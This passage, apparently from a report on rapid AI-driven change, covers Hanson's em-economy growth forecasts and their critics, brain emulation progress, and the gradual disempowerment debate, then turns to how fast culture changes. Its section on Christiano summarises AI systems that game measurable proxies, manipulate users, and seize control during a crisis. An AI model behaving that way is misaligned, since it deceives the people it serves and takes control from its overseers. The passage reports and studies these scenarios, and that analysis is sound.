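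Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, quotes the printer calculation in his review for Econlib (2016) and calls the growth forecast Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from raw materials to zoning rules. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, he predicts that the world economy will never double even in a year, whatever happens with AI. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. He thinks some city or nation would eventually remove its obstacles, because the first to do so could quickly dominate the others.

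The size of the bottlenecks matters more than their number. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out that such models depend on output growing exactly in proportion to hardware. If land or energy is slightly scarce, doubling the hardware might raise output by 87% instead of 100%. If ems keep investing the same share of output, the doubling time then rises from one month to a little over two months after 12 doublings. If doubling the hardware raises output by only 62%, it rises to about a year. A mild shortage would barely change Hanson's scenario, but a serious one would make the em economy more like AI 2027's.

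The printer is also weak evidence because it doesn't refine metals or make computer chips, which an em economy would need in enormous numbers. Hanson's second argument for fast growth is based on the distant past.

### The trend in earlier eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred model, the economy passes through eras, each with its own steady doubling time. He added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier era.

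| Era | Doubling time | Becomes dominant | Times faster than the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 |

If the next era is faster than industry by one of these factors, its doubling time is 6.3 years divided by 144, 152 or 246, which is between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Dividing the 15-year doubling time that Hanson gives for today's economy by the same factors gives three to five weeks, which is closer to the month he uses in the book.

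The close agreement gives a false impression of precision. Hanson also fitted a simpler model, which had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for his preferred model. The simpler model puts the next doubling time anywhere from 2.6 weeks to four years. He also tried to date the next era by assuming that the economy would grow as much in the industrial era as it had in the hunting or farming era, and got 1976 and 1996, which had both already passed.

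The preferred model implies that growth had not yet reached its full industrial rate in 2000, and that the world economy would be doubling about every 12.5 years by 2020. Growth hasn't sped up that way, and the actual doubling time is about 20 years, so the 6.3 years at the start of the calculation looks wrong. However, when Hanson gave the simpler model only the data up to 1900, it predicted a 35-fold increase in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold increase.

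It is also unclear whether history consists of separate eras. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open the possibility that growth accelerated continuously, in which case there would be less reason to expect another sudden jump of a hundredfold or more. Hanson wrote in the abstract of a later version that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a faster era. That seems about right. Growth has become dramatically faster before, so another acceleration isn't absurd, but three or four eras are too few to predict whether the next doubling time will be a month or a decade.

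### A month that lasts 83 years

An economy that doubles every month grows in a year by a factor of

2¹² = 4,096

An em city with an economy the size of Iceland's, about $35 billion a year, would overtake today's world economy within 12 months.

Growth would seem slow to the ems. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the month in which the economy doubles as 1,000 months, or about 83 years. For that em, the economy would grow by about 0.8% per experienced year, compared with about 3.5% a year for the world economy today.

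Hanson expects typical ems to run fast enough to fit a century of experience into one doubling of the economy, because an em's training is expensive and has to remain useful for a whole career.

| Event | Clock time | Time experienced by an em at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| A human's night of sleep | 8 hours | 11 months |
| Four years between em elections | 35 hours | 4 years |
| One doubling of the em economy | 1 month | 83 years |
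| The wait for the first ruling on Anthropic's blacklisting in 2026 | 5 months | 417 years |
| A US presidential term | 4 years | 4,000 years |

Em institutions can keep up without changing their procedures, while institutions in the other rapid-change scenarios have to skip steps or hand decisions to AI. An em court could spend two subjective years hearing witnesses and still rule within 18 hours of clock time, and an appeal might be over in the time a human sleeps.

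Physical work doesn't speed up in the same way. If a building takes three months to put up, an em who orders one waits 250 subjective years. The same limit applies to faster government. Hanson expects ems to make things locally, use modular buildings and largely avoid space travel. They can't easily avoid waiting for chip factories, and the economy can't double in a month unless the number of those factories doubles too.

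### Why the era ends so soon

Hanson expects the age of em to last only a year or two of calendar time. He estimates that hunting and farming each lasted for eight or nine doublings of output, and that industry has already lasted for more than nine. If output doubled every month, the age of em would reach a similar number in less than a year. Typical ems might still experience millennia in that time, he writes in *A Post-Em-Era Hint* on Overcoming Bias.

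Energy supply may set a similar limit. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, while about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use doubled with the economy, it would nearly equal that sunlight after 13 doublings. More efficient computers or power from space would allow more growth, but monthly doubling could not continue for long on one planet.

Hanson's forecast covers only "a year or two," so it offers no reassurance about later years. He doesn't know what would come next. One possibility is AI that engineers design without copying brains. Another is a new way for ems to share thoughts, which might make a still faster economy possible.

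### The people outside

Ordinary humans can't compete with ems for jobs and soon all have to retire, as Hanson explains in a summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. He expects these humans to be rich as a group because they owned everything from which the em economy grew. Their share of the world's wealth falls, but the amount they own rises. If their share halved every two months while total wealth doubled every month, after a year their share would be 1/64 of what it was and their wealth would be 64 times as large.

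Only people who own assets would gain directly. Hanson advises readers to move their assets away from dependence on wages before ems arrive. Someone with no savings would need help from relatives, charity or the state. If a legislature took a year to agree on a benefit, the economy would by then be 4,096 times as large as when the debate began.

Hanson compares humans in this world to today's retirees, whom younger people rarely rob or kill. Attacking retirees would threaten the property laws everyone relies on, and many workers have retired friends and relatives. He thinks ems (the copied minds) might leave humans alone for similar reasons, especially if both use the same courts and banks.

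Caplan objects that ems would have many generations in which to change their minds. Suppose each generation lasts 25 subjective years and has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property. At 1,000 times human speed, 40 generations pass in a calendar year, and the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

Over two years the risk is 33%. Caplan's own figure is about 40% a year because he assumes more generations. The calculation treats each generation's risk as independent. A stable legal system might make the risk fall over time, but ems would also have centuries to lose their ties to humans. Hanson answers that he offered only "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees.

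### Whether employers would copy obedient people

Caplan doubts that most ems would resemble the ambitious, sociable workers in Hanson's book. He thinks employers would choose to copy humble, obedient workaholics. In another post on Econlib (2016), he argues that copying would make slavery more effective. An employer could threaten a few dozen copies with death to find out how much they can achieve, and then punish every other copy that achieves less.

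Scott Alexander liked the book and accepted most of its claims about an em society, but he feared that employers would alter ems until little humanity remained. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes Alexander's prediction that companies would quickly suppress ems' sexual desire, use the equivalent of stimulants and end up with workers who never wanted to think about anything except the task.

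Hanson argues from the example of today's most productive people, who are seldom docile and don't work under threat of torture. Breaks make people more productive, and a wandering mind sometimes notices a problem that a focused one misses. He thinks pain motivates people mainly in routine physical labor. Wages near subsistence would also leave an owner little to gain, since a copied mind that costs $1 an hour to run and earns $1.10 is hardly worth stealing.

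Caplan then checked the book's claims on a few random pages and judged Hanson "only 80% wrong". In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson recalculated the figure from the same verdicts, leaving out some apparent misreadings, and got 63%, or 31% without the disagreements about docility. When Hanson asked for citations, Caplan pointed him to research on the economics of slavery. Hanson read up on it and reported in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* that he found no support for Caplan's claim that all ems would be slaves.

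Hanson has the better evidence about which workers produce the most, but an owner might accept lower output in return for control. This is especially likely at the beginning. Caplan says, in a clarification quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, that humans would then decide which brains to copy and most legal systems would not treat ems as people. Competition might later favor more independent ems, if their owners let them compete.

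In Hanson's scenario, society speeds up only if ems are free enough to form their own politics and culture. If they are obedient property, there are no em elections, em religions or clans with political interests. The economy might still double every month, but only human owners and officials would have power, and they would still act at human speed.

### Other AI is arriving first

Hanson assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. In the 2010s he estimated that ordinary AI research would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. He therefore thought ems would probably come first, even if they took a long time.

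Some readers of the book thought ems would build other AI within hours, leaving no em era to study. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson started from the middle of his range, three centuries, in which the economy would double 20 times. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, which would take ten months in an economy that doubled monthly. A typical em would experience at least ten centuries in that time. Hanson also doubted that assigning millions of ems to AI research would help much, because progress in some fields has increased only with about the square root of the number of researchers. By that rule, 100 times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast.

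This is a good argument about what would happen if ems came first, but they very probably won't. By 2026, AI not copied from a brain was solving major open problems in mathematics, while nobody had emulated a mouse. A reader commented that the post had "aged badly". The book assumes that intelligence will be too hard to understand, and so to build without copying a brain. The Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) had already identified this as one of the book's most uncertain assumptions.

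Hanson later broadened the forecast. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the next fast-growing economy to be based on AI, perhaps as emulations but perhaps in "more alien forms". Much of his economics would still apply, because ordinary AI can also be cheap to copy, run at different speeds and end after one task. His account of em families, religion and politics would be harder to apply, because he derived it from human habits.

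### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Brain emulation has made progress with insects. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulation of a fruit fly's brain controlling a simulated body. The simulated brain had 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, and the fly walked and groomed itself, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The simulated fly could not form memories. Hanson's economy would need emulations that can, because a worker without this ability could never learn a job.

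On September 3, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced a more complete wiring map, or connectome. It covers 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The nerve cord carries commands to the muscles, so including it makes the map more useful for simulating a body. Within days, people were posting videos of the virtual fly playing video games.

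The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies" and explains why these videos are less impressive than they look. The fly in the title had practiced one music track so heavily that it hardly used its vision, and it could not play others. The map records how many connections join two neurons, but it leaves out the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of the cells, so researchers have to guess these or fit them to data.

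*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The main obstacle is a lack of data, since nobody has recorded the activity of an entire brain at the level of single neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues think faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

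Checking brain maps is very slow. People spent 33 person-years correcting an earlier map of a fly's brain. At that rate, a human brain, with 86 billion neurons, would take about 20 million person-years. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and checking the images by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

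AI could make the checking much cheaper. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. But AI good enough to remove most of the remaining obstacles would probably also be good enough to do many of the jobs Hanson gives to ems. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers the hope that emulations could provide large amounts of trusted human thinking while superintelligence is being developed. To do so, emulations would have to arrive decades sooner than the Allen Institute expects, or superintelligence would have to arrive much later than most AI companies expect.

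### What human governments could do

Hanson mostly assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He considers laws that restrict copying, which could keep wages above subsistence, but thinks they would need strong cooperation among governments and a lot of surveillance. If an em economy doubled every month, a country that waited six months to permit ems would fall behind by a factor of 64, so each government would have a strong reason to permit them before its rivals did.

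By the same calculation, the best time to intervene is at the beginning. The first em city would be a cluster of data centers under human law, with human neighbors and electricity from a human-run company. American towns voted to limit data centers in November 2026, even though those data centers housed no ems seeking the right to vote. The city would also need chips from a few factories, and governments could inspect those factories or cut off the supply.

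Hanson later forecast that the transition to faster growth would take roughly a decade, long enough for two or three presidential elections and perhaps a treaty, all at human speed. The age of em that followed would last only about two years, which is how long a government might take to pass a single law on copying.

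## How competition removes people from the economy and the state

In Hanson's scenario, humans lose their jobs to copied minds that work for little more than the cost of their hardware, but they keep their property because the law still protects it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that this protection would last. They argue that markets and governments have served people mainly because they needed people, and would serve them less once AI did the work.

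Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step, with no sudden takeover. Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger, David Duvenaud and others published the argument in January 2025 and presented it that summer at ICML, a large machine learning conference. In most rapid-change scenarios, people move quickly because something alarms them, such as a stolen model or a foreign rival, but in this one each firm and ministry replaces people because AI is cheaper.

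### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need people in order to function. An employer pays wages because the business can't run without workers, and a government builds schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Implicit alignment is the resulting tendency of institutions to serve people. It is easy to overlook because it has always existed. It restrains even a dictator, who needs people to staff the secret police.

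The history of the American voting age is weak evidence against the theory. In 1971, while the government was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam, the states took only about 100 days to ratify a constitutional amendment that lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. The draft ended in 1973, but 18-year-olds still have the vote, so a right can evidently outlast the need that helped to win it. The evidence is weak because the government still needed young people as workers and taxpayers.

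AI could remove all of these needs within the same few decades.

| Lever | Why it works today | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Employers need workers | AI does the work for less |
| Spending | Firms depend on household customers | Households earn less, and firms sell more to one another |
| Strikes | A stoppage halts production | AI keeps production going |
| Taxes | The state lives largely on what people earn | The state lives on the profits of AI firms |
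| Military and police service | Soldiers and officers can refuse orders | Drones and automated surveillance replace them |
| Votes | Officials who ignore voters lose office | Officials still need votes, but AI writes and carries out policy |

### What each firm gains

Kulveit and colleagues describe today's economy as mostly people making things for other people. American consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to labor. Both figures result from millions of separate decisions to hire and buy, and AI could change those decisions one firm at a time.

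Suppose a wholesaler has costs of $95 for every $100 of sales. A rival lets AI choose suppliers and set prices without a manager's approval, which cuts its costs by 8%, to about $87. If the rival then lowers its prices by 6%, the first wholesaler has to sell goods that cost it $95 for $94. It must copy the rival or go out of business, and so must every other wholesaler, though only the rival wanted the change. Once they have all copied it, the managers are gone, customers pay less, and competition has brought profits back to about where they started.

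Firms have other reasons to replace people with AI. They can copy a good AI worker immediately, while a human replacement needs years of training. Employers pay payroll taxes on a clerk and must follow rules about hours and safety, few of which apply to software.

Earlier machines replaced workers too, but mostly at narrow tasks, so people moved into work the machines couldn't do. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to learn that part as well, which would leave displaced workers with no better work to move into.

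People could still grow richer for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people keep or increase their wealth but control a shrinking share of the economy. If people started with all the income, and their income grew 3% a year while the economy grew 20%, then after 20 years they would earn 1.8 times as much in an economy 38 times as large, and their share of income would have fallen to about 5%.

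Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, could follow from the same numbers. The supply of land is fixed, and if its price rose as fast as the economy, a plot that had cost one year's income would cost 21 years' income. Food and electricity could also become more expensive if AI firms outbid households for farmland and power, even while entertainment became almost free.

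### What each ministry gains

A government can save money by automating its offices, and AI that works as intended doesn't take bribes or build a private following. A state may also fear that an army with humans in it will lose to one without them. So far, AI has produced only modest gains in government offices, but the argument concerns much more capable systems.

Soldiers and police limit what a government can do to its own people. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the armed forces waiting nearby held back. Many of the men had family and neighbors in cities like Leipzig. A government with reliable drones could count on them to fire, and with good enough surveillance it might prevent the march.

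A company that supplies the AI could take over part of this role, much as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for certain purposes. The government then blacklisted Anthropic, which suggests that officials would not welcome such a check.

Voting is the hardest form of influence to take from people, because most democracies protect it by law. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to have less effect on what governments do. Legislators would ask AI which laws to pass, have it write them, and then ask it what they meant. Citizens who wanted to object to a law might need AI to understand it.

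### A state that stops taxing wages

A hypothetical country collects $100 billion a year in taxes, mostly from wages. Over 15 years, AI takes over most of the work, the government taxes AI firms instead, and its revenue doubles.

| | At the start | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| Taxes on AI firms | $5 billion | $175 billion |
| Other taxes | $15 billion | $15 billion |
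| Extra revenue if better schools raise wages by 5% | $4 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Extra revenue if new power stations raise AI profits by 5% | $0.25 billion | $8.75 billion |
| Wage taxes lost in a month-long general strike | $6.7 billion | $0.8 billion |

Suppose the schools and the power stations each cost $2 billion a year. At the start, the finance ministry has a selfish reason to fund the schools, because it gets back twice what it spends. After 15 years, the country can afford the schools more easily, since they take 1% of its revenue instead of 2%. But they now lose $1.5 billion a year, while the power stations return more than four times their cost.

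A general strike that once threatened almost 7% of the government's annual revenue now threatens 0.4%. If three equally large firms pay all the AI taxes, any one of them can threaten 29% of revenue by moving abroad. A minister therefore has much more reason to listen to one of these firms than to the union.

Citizens can still vote, and a party that promises good schools may win. If elections work well, that could be enough, because governments already pay for things that earn them nothing, such as care for people with dementia. The danger is that citizens now have only the vote, whereas they used to have influence through their wages, strikes and taxes as well.

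### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already depend largely on money that their citizens don't earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil, which takes few workers to produce. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI would give every government similar incentives. The name adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe hundreds of books and articles on the subject, many of which link oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies and civil war.

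Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to provide a similar share of revenue elsewhere, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

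Oil money alone doesn't determine how a government treats people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overlooks such differences when it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Oman and Saudi Arabia.

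Eibl and Hertog think rulers shared oil money where they feared a revolt. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to make revolts much easier to prevent, through surveillance and cheap drones. An AI-funded autocrat might therefore keep the money, like Equatorial Guinea's ruler, rather than share it, like Oman's.

Norway is the hopeful case. The state brought its oil under political control through heavy taxes and direct involvement in production (Listhaug 2005, *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*), and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil. Research cited by Drago and Laine found that countries with fairly strong democracies generally avoided the political damage associated with oil wealth. Most rich countries would be in the same position when advanced AI arrives. But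 Norwegians still work, and oil provides less than a third of the state's revenue, so Norway's experience doesn't show what happens when a government stops needing its people.

*The Intelligence Curse* also uses Norway and Congo as examples, but a reader objected that they differ in too many ways to prove much. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a fairer comparison, but they are still only two countries. AI also differs from oil because a company can't simply own a deposit of it. If several companies sell equally good AI, price competition might leave them little profit for a government to tax, and more of the gains would go to their customers.

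### How weakness spreads

A healthy state could try to correct an unhealthy economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this makes people more dependent on the state just as the state becomes less dependent on them. A worker who dislikes the government can still live on her wages, but someone who lives on a state payment relies on the government to keep paying and may hesitate to join a protest.

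Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies would have much larger profits and a strong interest in rules that let them replace more people. They could lobby for such rules, earn more as a result, and spend more on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could also affect politics through culture, by producing more and more of what people read and watch and so shaping what voters want.

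Later papers mostly develop parts of this argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the economic part to a flowchart, in which general-purpose AI displaces workers, who then can't afford to live. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, adds that people lose skills they no longer use. If officials hand decisions to AI because they are slow at making them, they get less practice, become worse at it, and have more reason to hand decisions over. After 20 years, a ministry might have no staff who knew how to take back control.

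### Why a gradual process can transform society quickly

Kulveit and colleagues assume no sudden jump in what AI can do, but gradual progress can still have sudden effects. A firm decides whether to replace workers with AI by comparing their costs, and a slow change in either cost can make switching worthwhile for a whole industry at once.

Suppose AI can do a certain office job for 130% of what a human costs, and its cost falls by 10% a year. It then costs 117% after one year, 105% after two and 95% after three. No employer would save money by switching until the third year, when all of them would. Differences in real employers' costs and caution would spread the change over several years, but it could still be much faster than the technical progress that caused it.

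Rising wages may also give people a false sense of security. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before AI can do everything. While AI does nine tenths of a job, the person who does the last tenth becomes more productive and can earn more. When AI learns the last tenth, employers no longer need that person. A government that waited for wages to fall would act very late.

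Expectations could speed up the change. It takes about ten years to train a surgeon. A student who expects AI to operate better by then may choose another career today, and a hospital may spend its training budget on robots. There would then be fewer surgeons, and more need for the robots, before AI could do the work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win contracts but let the AI's values shape the results, important work could drift away from human values while people were still nominally doing it.

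In *The Intelligence Curse*, an earlier version of his argument, Drago expected the outcome to be settled one to five years after AI became better and cheaper than people at most work. That seems plausible for employment but too fast for the state. Norway has had oil money for half a century and remains a democracy, and constitutions are deliberately hard to amend. In a later exchange with readers, the authors conceded that the pressure is often slow, because it works as competitive states and companies outgrow the others. They added that the process may take fewer years once AI speeds everything up.

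It also matters whether people could reverse the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence and any realistic way to restore it. By this definition, a country whose citizens had little influence in 2040 but could still win it back in 2044 would not be permanently disempowered. The second condition makes the definition harder to meet, and makes permanent disempowerment almost impossible to confirm while it is happening.

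### Christiano's earlier version

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar future in *What failure looks like* (2019), six years before Kulveit and colleagues. He starts from the fact that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure. A police force, for example, can measure reported crimes more easily than actual safety. If it uses powerful AI to reduce reports, the AI may at first prevent crime but may eventually find that discouraging victims from reporting works better.

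The same thing happens throughout society. Companies pursue profit by manipulating customers. Investors own shares in ever richer companies, but advisers manipulate them into thinking they influence the world. People notice that something is wrong but can't agree on what, and for a while they do get richer. Countries that try to slow the process fall behind. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and thinks there may be no single moment when everyone recognizes the failure.

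Christiano also describes a more violent ending, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until a war or a cyberattack gives them a chance to take control. Kulveit and colleagues leave that ending aside. Christiano assumes that nobody has learned how to make AI try to do what people intend, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if each system did what its owner asked.

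### Could owners and voters stay in charge?

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that human wages would disappear but argues that income would still go to people. AI systems don't own companies, so if they earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs did earn wages, the ease of copying them would push their wages down, and governments could tax what they earned. He expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people, which he considers a serious danger, but he doesn't see how competition would disempower the owners as well.

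Davidson argues that there are only a few leading countries and AI companies, so perhaps dozens of powerful people control them. If their AI is honest, it will tell them that they are about to lose power, and they will have strong reasons to listen and to make a deal with one another. He guesses that a world where everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI.

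Kulveit replied that formal power and real power can separate. Much of British government still happens in the name of the king, who decides almost none of it. He also asked whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the state as an institution, presidents might end up approving whatever the AI proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship.

The comparison with kings also helps his critics, because English kings fought to keep their power and it took violence or the threat of it to remove them. Charles I was executed in 1649 after a civil war, and James II fled in 1688 when an army landed. Powerful people in an age of AI would presumably notice they were losing power and fight as well. One of his co-authors suggested a less violent route, in which leaders knowingly accept a deal that makes them rich for a century and leaves their AI in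 charge afterward. Rivals might have to accept similar deals to keep up.

Davidson's argument about the owners is stronger, since nobody has explained in detail how a handful of well-advised people would lose everything. But he and Kulveit agree about nearly everyone else. For someone with no shares and no job, it may make little difference whether a few billionaires or nobody is in control. Carvalho (2025) of the University of Oxford also explores a future in which advanced AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, though he treats it as an unlikely extreme.

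Share ownership is already very uneven, and people can live on shares only if a state protects their property. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work. If wages were gone, a single confiscation or bad law could leave her with nothing.

### Could people use AI and the law to resist?

AI could also make ordinary people more powerful. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar. Such an AI might read every bill, warn its user about harmful ones and negotiate with other people's AIs. It would help most if people could trust it. In Christiano's scenario, AI advisers add to the problem because companies have trained them to keep their users satisfied.

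Davidson adds that a slow problem leaves time to respond. Once gradual disempowerment has begun, he argues, people will understand it much better and have better AI to help them. He also thinks the scenario requires AI to stay slightly untrustworthy for years, which he doubts would happen because millions of AIs would be working on the flaw. Kulveit denies that the scenario requires such a flaw. He thinks AI that does what its developer wants can be enough to cause it.

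Laws can keep people in jobs that machines could do. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own gasoline since 1949, so attendants do it for them. The law has survived partly because drivers can't buy this service from abroad. If a country required its factories or software companies to employ humans, they would have to compete with foreign companies that had no such rule. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect required human oversight, limits on what AI can own and taxes on its earnings to work mostly as stopgaps, unless many countries adopt them together. Companies also have more reason to evade these rules when complying is expensive.

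*Position* recommends passing a tax on AI use early, while governments still have reasons to care about their citizens. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies with human owners, called A-corps, through which AI agents could be liable for harm. The paper answers the possible objection that A-corps would let AI take over more of the economy by arguing that AI's share will grow anyway and that the main remedies for lost influence are political.

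Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks these scenarios underestimate the political response. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, so society moves toward disaster with little resistance. He expects strikes, mass movements and countermovements, and thinks people may react strongly to AI they only anticipate. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity, and it could come before the technology people fear.

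The elections of November 2026 support his view, since American towns voted to limit data centers while unemployment was still low. But a local employer can replace its staff with AI that runs in another state. To interrupt the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the opposition would have to change what employers and governments gain by replacing people.

### The levers in 2026

Labor's share of American income has fallen, but the timing doesn't suggest that AI is the cause. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that labor's share in businesses outside farming was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. The share had been about 63% in 2000, and most of the fall came before useful chatbots existed. At the average pace since 2000, the share would take about 150 years to reach zero. The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues describe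 as stable for a century comes from a different measure, so their starting point may be less steady than they suggest.

Overall unemployment was still low in the spring of 2026, but young people in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, seem to be doing worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records to track employment in these occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to workers in less exposed jobs, while it held steady among older workers in the same occupations. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies may explain part of this. In March 2026, Anthropic's economists reported no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but they found tentative signs of slower hiring among the young.

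One would expect this pattern at an early stage, because not hiring a beginner is easier than dismissing an experienced worker. The pattern could also go no further, if beginners find other work or learn to use AI better than experienced workers do.

The US government's dependence on workers has hardly changed. Taxes on individual incomes and payrolls provided more than 80% of federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, and corporate taxes provided less than 10%. By Drago and Laine's test, the United States is far from being an oil state. The government would lose most of its income if people stopped working, so it still has a strong financial reason to keep them employed.

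These statistics could miss a shift in who makes decisions. A company may keep its staff and pay them well while AI chooses its suppliers, prices and investments, and labor's share of income would then stay high. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to measure how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much it spends without supervision, and its share of the economy, counted separately from labor's and capital's.

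## How fast culture can change

Culture here means the beliefs, values and customs that people share and the attachments they form. It can change faster or more slowly than the economy and the state. For example, a country could hand most of its work and administration to AI while its people kept the beliefs they grew up with.

Most rapid-change scenarios barely cover how fast culture can change. AI 2027 estimates robot production and chip supplies in detail, but its main cultural forecast is that by July 2027, 10% of Americans, mostly young people, will consider an AI "a close friend". Hanson wrote at length about customs, but only those of copied minds.

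Culture could change quickly in at least four ways, and each has its own pace.

| How culture changes | What sets the pace |
|---|---|
| Adults change their minds | How often something makes them reconsider, and whether the change lasts |
| Younger people replace older ones | Births and deaths |
| AI produces and selects what people read and watch | How much of it comes through AI, and how fast AI can try out new versions |
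| AI systems take part in culture themselves | How many people form relationships with them, and how much AIs pass on to one another |

### How often adults change their minds

Much of the movement in opinion polls is noise. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two explanations for why people change their answers to the same question. One is that they have updated their views, and the new answer becomes the starting point for any later change. The other is that they have settled dispositions, formed by early adulthood, and their answers vary around them.

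Three interviews are enough to distinguish a lasting change of mind from a temporary fluctuation in someone's answers. Someone who changed her mind between the first and second interviews should repeat the new answer in the third. If her answer only fluctuated, she is about as likely to return to the old one as to repeat the new one.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of them had really changed their minds, about 129 would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The difference is 18 people, less than 1% of the sample. Even if twice that many had changed their minds, they would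 be under 2%.

Researchers tested 183 questions about attitudes and behavior. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and on the rest, an estimated 5% of the sample or less changed lastingly. On some questions, including whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, only people aged 30 or younger showed lasting change. Changes in behavior, such as starting to attend church, were more likely to last than changes in private opinion, probably because new friends and routines kept them going.

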